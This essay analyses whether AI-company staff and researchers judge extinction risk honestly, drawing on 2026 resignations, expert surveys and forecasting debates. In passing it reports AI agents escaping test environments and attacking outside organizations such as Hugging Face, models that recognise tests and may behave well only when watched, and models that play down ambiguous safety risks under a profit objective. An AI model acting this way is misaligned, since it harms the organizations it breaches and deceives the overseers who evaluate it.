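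According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. His warning therefore went against his own interest, although he kept his OpenAI shares and gained a great deal of attention. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead. But he predicted that a company under pressure would eventually cut corners, and he thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China was helping staff justify pressing on. His resignation is good evidence of what he believes, but weaker evidence of how Anthropic behaves.

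More senior people had given similar warnings. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had come second to "shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 reached about a million people in two days. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, suggests that the timing helped, because Americans had turned against data centres that year. He also mentions the availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for people finding a claim more plausible just because they keep hearing it. This can happen with true and false warnings alike, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right.

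Public resignations also give a biased picture of what staff think, because employees who have become more worried may say so when they resign, while those who have become less worried will probably keep working without announcing it.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with Coxon but stayed. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. Marks, who also stayed, said current methods only "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour. He thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

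Paul Christiano was one of the optimists whom AI Impacts interviewed in 2019. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of people permanently losing control of AI very soon. He took a safety role at OpenAI to reduce that risk. If he had adjusted his beliefs to suit the job, he would presumably have become less worried, at least about OpenAI's own work.

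An employee of an AI company can reasonably stay even if she thinks the risk of extinction is high. Suppose she puts the risk at 10% and thinks her work lowers it by a hundredth of a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that would save about 800,000 lives on average. But if her work mostly speeds up the race and raises the risk by the same amount, it would cause about 800,000 deaths on average. Her estimate of the overall risk could be the same in both cases. She has strong reasons to hope that her work helps and will get very little feedback about whether it does, so motivated reasoning could easily affect her judgement of its effect, even if her estimate of the overall risk is honest.

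### The failures and pauses of 2026

PBS reported that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out. At the end of July, Anthropic said that its models had breached three organizations during faulty tests, some dating from April, according to Anadolu Agency.

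These incidents show that the companies had overestimated their safeguards, but not why. Motivated reasoning could have made them overconfident, but so could inexperience, haste or the difficulty of containing such systems. The list of incidents also leaves out cases of too much caution, because when a company worries too much about a test and adds safeguards it didn't need, there is no incident to report. Honest evaluators who erred equally often in both directions would therefore still appear in the news only when they had been too relaxed.

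A company could make this easier to judge by recording its confidence before each test. If it was 99% sure that each of 300 test environments would hold, about three should fail. If 15 failed, it was overconfident. To find out whether motive had contributed, investigators could check whether the overconfidence was worse for the models the company most wanted to release.

Both companies also acted in ways that a simple profit motive wouldn't predict. They took steps to pause training while they investigated. In September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI's own staff had found the problem, and shelving a finished product is expensive. Anthropic publicly disclosed breaches by its own models when it could have tried to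 keep them quiet.

Still, the companies had interests besides quick sales. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Nolan notes that companies must describe the risks to investors in a prospectus before such a sale. A company that hides a serious failure may face lawsuits and angry customers when the failure comes out. So even a purely selfish company might disclose a breach or delay a model likely to embarrass it.

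The pauses also had limits. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. A company would give stronger evidence that it cares about safety if it disclosed failures that outsiders were unlikely to discover, or held back a product whose faults would mostly hurt people who couldn't sue. Outsiders rarely know enough to tell whether a company has done either.

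### Danger as an advertisement

Many people suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products sound powerful. Weeks before Anthropic hoped to sell shares, Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that many commentators called this either a disastrous slip or deliberate "fear marketing".

Sun thinks some talk of safety does serve the companies' interests, by helping them recruit. For about five years, she says, AI companies mostly addressed investors and potential recruits. Many of the best researchers cared about safety, so even an executive who didn't care had a reason to pretend. Google promised an ethics board when it bought DeepMind, for example. But the public could hear these statements too, and many concluded that the companies were risking people's jobs and perhaps their lives.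 Executives who now promise that AI will only be a helpful tool therefore seem to be changing their story.

The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that the worrying systems are mainly agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few restrictions. He doubts that such agents could become superintelligent, but considers them dangerous enough without that. He thinks AI companies could stop developing them with almost no loss of revenue, and guesses that they carry on because their leaders believe superintelligence will save the world or destroy it. If he is right, the companies' warnings are sincere but rest on quasi-religious beliefs. He may underestimate the commercial motive, since an agent that can work for days without help is roughly what a business would need to replace an employee.

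Comparing what people say in public and in private can help separate advertising from sincere concern. Sun's interviews were off the record, and researchers told her much the same things that Hubinger and Marks later posted. Anonymous conversations don't win customers, so marketing is an unlikely motive for what the researchers told Sun, though social pressure could still have led them to repeat what their colleagues expect to hear.

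The wording of the warnings also makes them an unlikely form of advertising. An advertiser would want people to think that a product is powerful and that its maker can control it, but Hubinger said that his company had no plan for controlling superintelligence. Axios compares this to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe and that nobody knows how to prevent it.

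Systematic data on when a company's staff issue warnings would help show whether the warnings are advertising. If warnings became more frequent before each fundraising round and rarer afterwards, advertising would be a more likely explanation. A single warning before a share sale is very weak evidence, particularly when a colleague's resignation prompted it.

Sun checks the companies' warnings by asking independent experts who have nothing to sell. Because these experts share the companies' worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons, she concludes that those worries probably aren't hype. This works only if the experts didn't all learn about AI risk from the same few people. A sincere warning can also attract investors, so a rise in a company's valuation doesn't show whether its warnings were sincere.

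### When a model does the assessing

Companies use both AI models and human evaluators in their own assessments. Barrett and colleagues took a similar approach, using 50 copies of a small OpenAI model to play different experts and estimate how likely various doubts about a safety case were to hold up. The simulated panel estimated a 66% chance that evaluators would bias their tasks under pressure. Repeated runs gave similar answers, which shows that the model's estimates were consistent but not that they were accurate.

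*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested whether a stated business objective is enough to change the judgement of an AI model, which, unlike an employee, has no shares or career to protect. Eight models, each from a different company, acted as financial assistant to an imaginary manufacturer of cleaning products. Each model read one document that contained an ambiguous warning sign and a reassuring explanation from an expert at the firm. In one document, accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator said they were still below the level that required a report.

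The experiment paired each of three documents with three sets of instructions. The first set gave no business objective. The second made maximizing profitability the main objective and included a warning against both raising trivial problems and missing serious ones. The third also described the costs of each kind of mistake. Each of eight models responded to every combination 50 times, for a total of 3,600 trials, and a panel of three other models scored the answers.

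| | No business objective | Profit objective | Profit objective with costs of both mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended telling the board | 74.4% | 60.5% | 66.0% |
| Acknowledged the risk but dismissed it on financial grounds | 6.4% | 11.9% | 11.2% |
| Change in answers that accepted the reassuring explanation | | +6.8 points | +5.4 points |

Models with a profit objective also rated the same evidence as less severe. More than 99% of their written reasoning acknowledged the risk in every condition, so they hadn't overlooked it. Models without the objective often reasoned that investigating now would be cheaper than an accident later. This argument was less common among models with the objective, which were more likely to cite costs as a reason to do nothing.

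The effect was about 21 percentage points in OpenAI's o4-mini but close to zero in three other models, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. In a small follow-up, it nearly disappeared in o4-mini when the model reasoned for longer. The effect appeared only where the evidence was ambiguous. When a document described an obvious and immediate danger, every model flagged it.

A critic could say that the models were just following instructions, not engaging in what So calls motivated reasoning. In response, So argues that a safety objective produced no comparable shift in the other direction, as it should have if the models simply followed whatever objective they had. This isn't conclusive, because the firm's written policies already asked for caution about safety, and another instruction to be careful may have added nothing. The severity ratings are also hard to interpret, since a model might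 have taken "severity" to mean importance to the business. The recommendation to tell the board is easier to interpret, because it determines what human decision-makers hear about.

Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four AI agents identical medical data and described the exposure as alcohol, a COVID-19 vaccine or an unnamed substance. The agents were most likely to conclude that the exposure caused cancer when it was labelled alcohol and least likely when it was labelled a vaccine, in line with their earlier beliefs. Yang argues that such a change in conclusions shows only that the description matters, and that to show motivated reasoning, researchers also have to examine how an agent searched for and weighed the evidence. Some agents also changed how they analysed the data, but Yang considers this only suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning.

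Both experiments tested models, so they don't show that employees of AI companies reason the same way. But they do suggest that a company can't get an impartial assessment just by handing the job to a model. If the model's instructions mention the company's commercial goals, it may dismiss ambiguous warnings without being asked to. A company can easily check for this by running the same assessment with and without a profit objective and comparing the answers. But removing the objective wouldn't remove beliefs the model acquired in training, which are the problem Yang found.

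### What outside evaluators could correct

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let in outside evaluators, who could correct several of the faults described above. They could choose some of the proxy tasks, read the records of tests that went wrong, and check whether managers had answered doubts recorded by staff. They could also investigate accidents. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

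Outside evaluators add more when they work differently from the company's own staff. Suppose the staff miss 30% of serious faults. If outsiders also miss 30% but make unrelated mistakes, only 9% of faults will escape both groups. If the outsiders use the company's tasks and data, and therefore miss 80% of the faults that the staff missed, 24% will escape. A company can make outside evaluation nearly useless by controlling what evaluators see, even if it doesn't influence their judgements.

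Evaluators have interests too. They may want the company to invite them back, or hope to work there one day, as AI companies are hiring many independent experts. Others may have built a reputation on finding dangers. Barrett and colleagues would accept biases on both sides as long as they roughly balance, but nobody can guarantee that they will.

Some problems would remain even with perfectly impartial evaluators. Coxon told Axios that models now routinely recognize when someone is testing them, and a model that behaves well only during tests could fool outsiders as easily as staff. Evaluators also cannot stop a release unless a law or contract gives them that power. The head of Anthropic's alignment science team has already said publicly that the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence, and it is still building more capable models, so confirmation from evaluators might not change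 what it does.

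## What AI researchers say when they are surveyed

The resignations and interviews of 2026 came from a small number of people at a few companies. Surveys reach hundreds or thousands of AI researchers, and some record where respondents work. If salaries shape opinion, people in industry should worry less about AI than academics with similar training.

### Tool or agent

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people, out of 1,090 whom Field emailed. Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a single Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the survey.

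Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and Field found two clusters of belief in their answers. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

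The clusters are fairly loose. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, so one may explain only about 6% of the variation in the other. The beliefs within each cluster also support each other logically. Someone who thinks AI will never have goals has a good reason to think that switching it off will be easy, so the clusters alone don't show that anyone is following a group.

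| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

People in industry were the most inclined to call the risks overstated, as the salary theory predicts. But every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of 1/7, and every average for industry is a multiple of 1/14, which suggests that only about seven safety researchers and 14 people in industry answered. The gap between industry and academia was 0.3, and chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.36 with groups this small. The gap of 1.7 between safety researchers and academics is much too large to be chance, but one would also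 expect it if worried people choose to work on safety.

Two other results don't fit the salary theory well. People in industry were the least likely to say that safety work wastes time, although someone who resented interference with a product would presumably say so. This difference could also be chance, and engineers may have been thinking of the safety work that keeps a product reliable. Industry staff were also the most doubtful that existing methods could produce AGI, a view they are unlikely to have picked up from their employers' marketing. Anyone with that doubt has an honest reason to think the risks are overstated.

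### Whether sceptics know the arguments

Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. But in the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the remaining 16% or so knew a little about it. So more than 37% had heard of instrumental convergence, because some of the 63% had heard of it too.

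People who knew the field's ideas were more worried. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" well (ways of supervising systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else. Safety researchers account for part of this gap. None of the seven can have agreed, because their average score was only 1.29. If about 20 people knew the term well, three of them agreed. If those 20 included all seven safety researchers, three of the other 13 agreed, or 23%.

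Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with alignment research than from disagreement with it. That could be right, since people can't be persuaded by arguments they haven't encountered. But scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, because someone who has good reasons to think AGI is far away also has good reasons not to study its dangers.

A small example shows how the second explanation could account for the same data. Suppose 50 researchers are worried about AI and 50 aren't, for reasons that have nothing to do with the safety literature. Forty of the worried researchers and ten of the others then read it, and none of them change their minds. Of the 50 who have read the literature, 80% are worried, compared with 20% of the 50 who haven't.

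A sceptic could use the same reasoning to argue that worry comes from ignorance of how AI works, since Field found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about standard machine learning. Neither correlation shows whether the knowledge or the opinion came first.

Field's experiment with reading passages comes closer to doing so. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned texts and rated the nine statements before and after. One text was by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, on why alignment is difficult. The second was Bill Joy's well-known warning about technology in general, and the third was Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of the near future. The fourth, for comparison, was a *WIRED* article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

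Their opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Readers liked Russell's text best, but texts as different as Aschenbrenner's and the *WIRED* article drew similar responses. This is only weak evidence against the idea that sceptics simply haven't met the arguments, because only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, and the reading took less than five minutes. The study could easily have missed a real but modest effect.

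Field thinks people may have been defensive. Some may have been, but others gave specific objections, such as that the text assumed a trend on a graph would continue. An honest reader who finds that flaw shouldn't change their mind either.

### What worries researchers most

Field's industry group was tiny, so a much larger survey gives a better test of the salary theory. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes reading and classifying 3,718 of the answers by hand.

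| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Karanam concludes that researchers worry far more about how people use AI now than about extinction. The 3.4% figure for extinction depends partly on how she drew the categories. She counted answers about alignment, advanced AI, human disempowerment and a general lack of safety separately, and adding them all would bring the total to at most 12%. Researchers can also be very worried about extinction without worrying about it most. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction in 2060 may still name fake news as their main worry because it is already happening.

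Karanam found that similar shares of academic and industry researchers named existential risk. This counts against a strong form of the salary theory, in which people stop seeing the danger once a company pays them. It doesn't rule out a weaker effect. If 700 of the answers came from industry (an invented figure), 3.4% would be about 24 people, and chance could easily produce any number from 15 to 33. "Industry" presumably also includes many people whose employers will never build a superintelligence and so have no reason to hide its dangers.

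If salaries were distorting opinion, people in industry should be less likely to name job losses, the concentration of power or the conduct of large technology companies, which are all complaints about what their employers do. That would be a better test, but Karanam doesn't break down those answers by employer.

### How the wording changes the number

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, the project that interviewed the four optimists in 2019. According to its *FAQ*, it surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered.

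AI Impacts asked some AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers. The mean is much higher because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities.

AI Impacts also asked about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents gave a probability for each of five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, with extinction as an example of the worst. According to *ai impacts 2023 expert survey on progress in ai*, the median for "extremely bad" was also 5%, but the mean was only 9%. Since extinction counts as extremely bad, the mean should hardly be lower than for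 the direct question. One possible explanation is that the direct question also covered permanent loss of power, which some people may not consider extremely bad. Another is that people think more about the alternatives when they see five outcomes listed than when they are asked about a single disaster.

Wording changes forecasts of dates even more. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines would be able to automate every occupation, the date was 2098. Machines that do every task better than people could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close together. In the 2023 survey the gap was even larger, at more than 69 years according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Eight years of progress in AI changed the forecasts much less than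 the choice of question did. Between 2016 and 2024, the date for high-level machine intelligence moved by only 19 years, from 2061 to 2042.

AI Impacts collected the answers to its 2024 survey that December but didn't publish them until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial site Portfolio, compared the results with the previous year's. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment had doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

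The rise in the median from 5% to 10% probably exaggerates the change. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can double when only a few of them become more worried. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report in the journal version of the 2023 survey that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In 2024 the figure was 51% across three wordings combined. Both surveys came too early to show how researchers reacted to the escapes and attacks of 2026.

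Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that somebody will build high-level machine intelligence. Answers to those questions mislead only readers who forget the assumption, as with Yampolskiy's figure of 99%. Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had analysed the risk carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI might cause extinction.

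Critics have also pointed out that some of AI Impacts' funding came from organizations that promote effective altruism. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that she had written one of the best collections of arguments against expecting extinction, and that her colleagues disagree about AI more than people think. She thought somebody should ask whether researchers consider existential risk a concern. The funding is a reason to read the survey questions closely. AI Impacts publishes their wording, so critics can check it for bias without guessing at anyone's motives.

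The London question has the opposite bias, because respondents have to think of extinction themselves. This probably explains much of why 3% of researchers named existential risk in one survey while about half gave it at least a 10% chance in another. The forum post *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* argues that people who give a probability when asked may not hold any stable belief about the outcome. If so, some respondents came up with their estimates of 10% or more while filling in the survey, and those estimates are unlikely to affect how they work.

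### Who answers

AI Impacts sent the 2024 survey to 19,874 email addresses. About 10% of people replied, and 1,580 responses remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. If everyone who didn't reply would have given a chance of less than 10%, the share of all researchers giving at least 10% would be about 5%, not 51%. If they would all have given at least 10%, the share would be about 95%. The true share is presumably far from both extremes, but a large sample can't correct for differences between people who reply and people who don't.

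Some sceptics did not take the survey for reasons related to its subject. Dietterich's refusal, for example, probably removed a low estimate. Others were busy. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she rarely answers requests from strangers, and she suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply. She also complained that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose participants often care more about present harms.

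The staff of leading AI companies are the most important group missing from the surveys for testing the salary theory. AI Impacts thinks they were probably under-represented, because their employers now publish less in the journals and conferences it recruits from. Interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research don't fill this gap, because Palisade found people through its own contacts and admits that members of safety teams are over-represented. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports that Palisade has published 12 interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at about half and Neel Nanda at 10% or more. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

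Very different groups have answered roughly the same question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. In February 2026, 59 leading members of the existential risk and AI safety communities estimated the risk up to 2100. The audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard gave its estimates before the event began.

| Who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
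| AI researchers, 2024 | 10% | 18.3% |
| Leaders in existential risk and AI safety, 2026 | 25% | 34% |
| Audience at the Harvard event | about 50% | 50.5% |

The Harvard audience was more worried than the people who work on the problem professionally. Its members had chosen to attend an event about AI catastrophe, and they answered a slightly different question by choosing from ranges of numbers. They were clearly not a fair sample of Harvard, but the same kind of selection is harder to spot in a survey that draws on respected conferences.

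### Differences between organizations

In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, ran an early survey that recorded where respondents worked. He wrote to people researching long-term AI questions at several organizations, including MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy, and 44 replied. In one question, he asked for the probability that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended.

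The average answer was 80% at MIRI and about 21% at OpenAI. Respondents who named an employer other than MIRI averaged 28%. These averages are equally consistent with AI companies making their staff complacent and with MIRI making its staff gloomy. Selection alone could also produce the whole gap. Only 27 people named an employer, and five of them worked at MIRI, so one or two unusual answers could have moved an average a long way. None of the 27 worked at DeepMind.

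A separate survey of 75 researchers, from August 2020, suggests that the survey format also affected the answers. Its mean estimate was 23%, compared with 40% in Bensinger's survey, even though its question was broader, covering existential catastrophe from AI of any kind, including deliberate misuse. Without MIRI staff, Bensinger's mean would still be about 35%. Respondents in 2020 chose from a list of possible answers, with 14 below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low numbers seem normal. Bensinger let people write any number, and some of them knew that he considered the risk high.

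In 2017, after talking to a colleague elsewhere, he had also predicted in writing that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organizations would give more than a 10% chance to a very similar outcome. In his survey, only 11 of the 19 respondents who most closely matched that group did, or 58%. He reported that his prediction had failed, which is some evidence that he wasn't running the survey just to confirm his own view.

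### Whether the beliefs come in bundles

Surveys could also show whether people judge each question about AI on its merits. Alignment might be easy while AI remained very dangerous for other reasons, such as terrorism or a government that uses it to stay in power for ever. Some people should hold this combination of views if they judge each question separately, so finding almost nobody who does would suggest that people sort into ideological camps.

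Suppose half of all researchers think alignment is hard, and half also think the other dangers are grave. If the two beliefs were unrelated, 25% of researchers would think alignment is easy and the other dangers are grave. A lower figure could mean that people were following a group, but it could also arise because both beliefs depend on how capable people expect AI to become. Suppose half of the researchers expect very capable AI, and 80% of them think alignment is hard and 80% think the other dangers are grave. Among the rest, each figure is 20%. Even if the two beliefs are unrelated within each half, only 16% of all researchers will think alignment is easy and the other dangers are grave. A fair test would therefore compare people who agree about how capable AI will be.

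Some people hold the mixed view. One London respondent wasn't worried about a superintelligence going rogue, but was worried about criminals, armies and greedy companies using much stupider systems. One of Field's respondents said that the most pressing risk was unethical corporations, not an evil AI. These answers don't show how common this view is.

Other results show that many researchers belong to neither camp completely. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% must have agreed with both. That position is coherent, but it fits neither side's stereotype. The belief that some AI systems may have welfare of their own was also almost unrelated to respondents' other views.

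The news outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, published on the Romanian site Playtech, describes the results. About 64% thought it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, so at least 12% must have believed both. Grace and colleagues found something similar in 2023: 59% of those who expected more harm than good still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

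A study published by MIT in June 2026 provides a rougher check. In it, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk and picked their three greatest concerns. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists, followed by the centralization of power at 23.5%. If the experts had belonged to two equal camps, each agreeing on a different three risks, six risks would each have appeared on about half of the lists.

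These results make complete bundling unlikely, but none of them tests whether people think alignment will be easy while seeing grave dangers elsewhere. AI Impacts may already have the data to check this. Its 2023 survey covered extinction as well as misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality, and more than half of respondents thought each of several such dangers deserved substantial or extreme concern. Researchers could take respondents who expect high-level machine intelligence at about the same date and count how many worry a great deal about authoritarian control but hardly at all about extinction.

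## The experiment that made worried experts and sceptical forecasters debate

Long debates between people who disagree about AI risk can show whether argument changes their minds, which a survey of their opinions can't. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has organized two such debates. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts on these subjects, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a track record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants went through four stages over four months, with incentives to predict accurately and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

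Neither group persuaded the other much. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Critics suspected that the participants hadn't argued properly. Scott Alexander suggested that many had never really encountered the case for AI risk, and that a couple of months discussing it alongside a dozen other questions wasn't long enough to absorb it. One participant who took AI seriously admitted that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that smart people considered recent AI advances hype, so he wasn't ready to answer them.

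### Eight weeks of argument

The institute recruited 22 people for a smaller, more intensive debate in April and May 2023 to find out whether more effort would help. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the debate. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the institute expected each of them to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%.

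Participants earned an hourly wage regardless of what they concluded. The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and questioned experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side. They summarized each other's views and looked for evidence that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

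All 22 participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
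| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

After eight weeks, the sceptics' highest estimate was still below the concerned participants' lowest. The gap between the two groups' medians had shrunk by about five percentage points, but the sceptics' arguments explain little of this change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of the three halved an estimate of 60% partly for this reason.

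The institute chose participants in a way that made agreement less likely. It picked sceptics who had already spent months in the tournament without becoming very worried, which ruled out anyone the usual arguments had easily persuaded. It found concerned participants partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, so they may represent effective altruists better than they represent worried experts in general. The study shows that some thoughtful people still disagree widely after a long debate, but with only 22 participants it can't show how common this is. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), with a subtitle about "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

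### Whether they understood each other

At the end of the project, the institute asked participants for the best arguments on each side, and the two groups gave largely the same answers. Sceptics said that extinction would take many unlikely steps, that killing everybody is very hard, and that theory deserves little weight without real examples. Concerned participants attributed the same three arguments to them. The sceptics likewise knew that the other side thinks alignment is technically difficult and expects competition to make developers careless. This is evidence against the suspicion of the tournament's critics that the two sides disagreed because they hadn't engaged with each other's arguments.

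This experiment is a better test than Field's reading experiment of whether sceptics just don't know the arguments. Field's participants spent less than five minutes on a text, whereas these sceptics had studied the arguments for weeks and could explain them. Yet the sceptics' median forecast rose by only two hundredths of a percentage point. People can summarize an argument without grasping why others find it convincing, and some participants complained that the other side still misunderstood them. But ignorance of the arguments probably explains little of the gap between these two groups.

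### What a crux is worth

The two sides might also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen over the next few years. In that case, they could wait and see who was right. Participants therefore looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds about the larger question. They and the institute's staff came up with about 250. The institute turned the best into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. Nearly all would have answers by 2030.

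A good crux needs an answer that would greatly change people's views and that is still uncertain. If everyone is sure that a terrifying event won't happen, they will learn almost nothing when it doesn't.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%. She thinks some reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. Her average estimate afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is, will be:

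0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%

The average has to equal her present estimate. If she expected the news to leave her at 22% on average, she would already have a reason to say 22% today. But she does expect to move one way or the other, and a crux is more valuable the more uncertainty she expects it to remove. The usual measure of uncertainty, in bits, is:

uncertainty = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

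Here p is her estimate. Her uncertainty is 0.811 bits at 25%, 0.335 at 6.2% and 0.878 at 29.7%. Her expected uncertainty after the crux resolves is 0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.878, or about 0.769 bits. The crux therefore removes 0.042 bits on average, about 5% of what she would learn from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The best question for the median concerned participant removed a similar share. The best one for the median sceptic would remove nearly 10% of a much smaller uncertainty.

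Sceptics couldn't expect to change their minds by much without contradicting themselves. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance to later raising it to 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of believing 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

The two sides also wanted to know different things. The table gives each group's median answers.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
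|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
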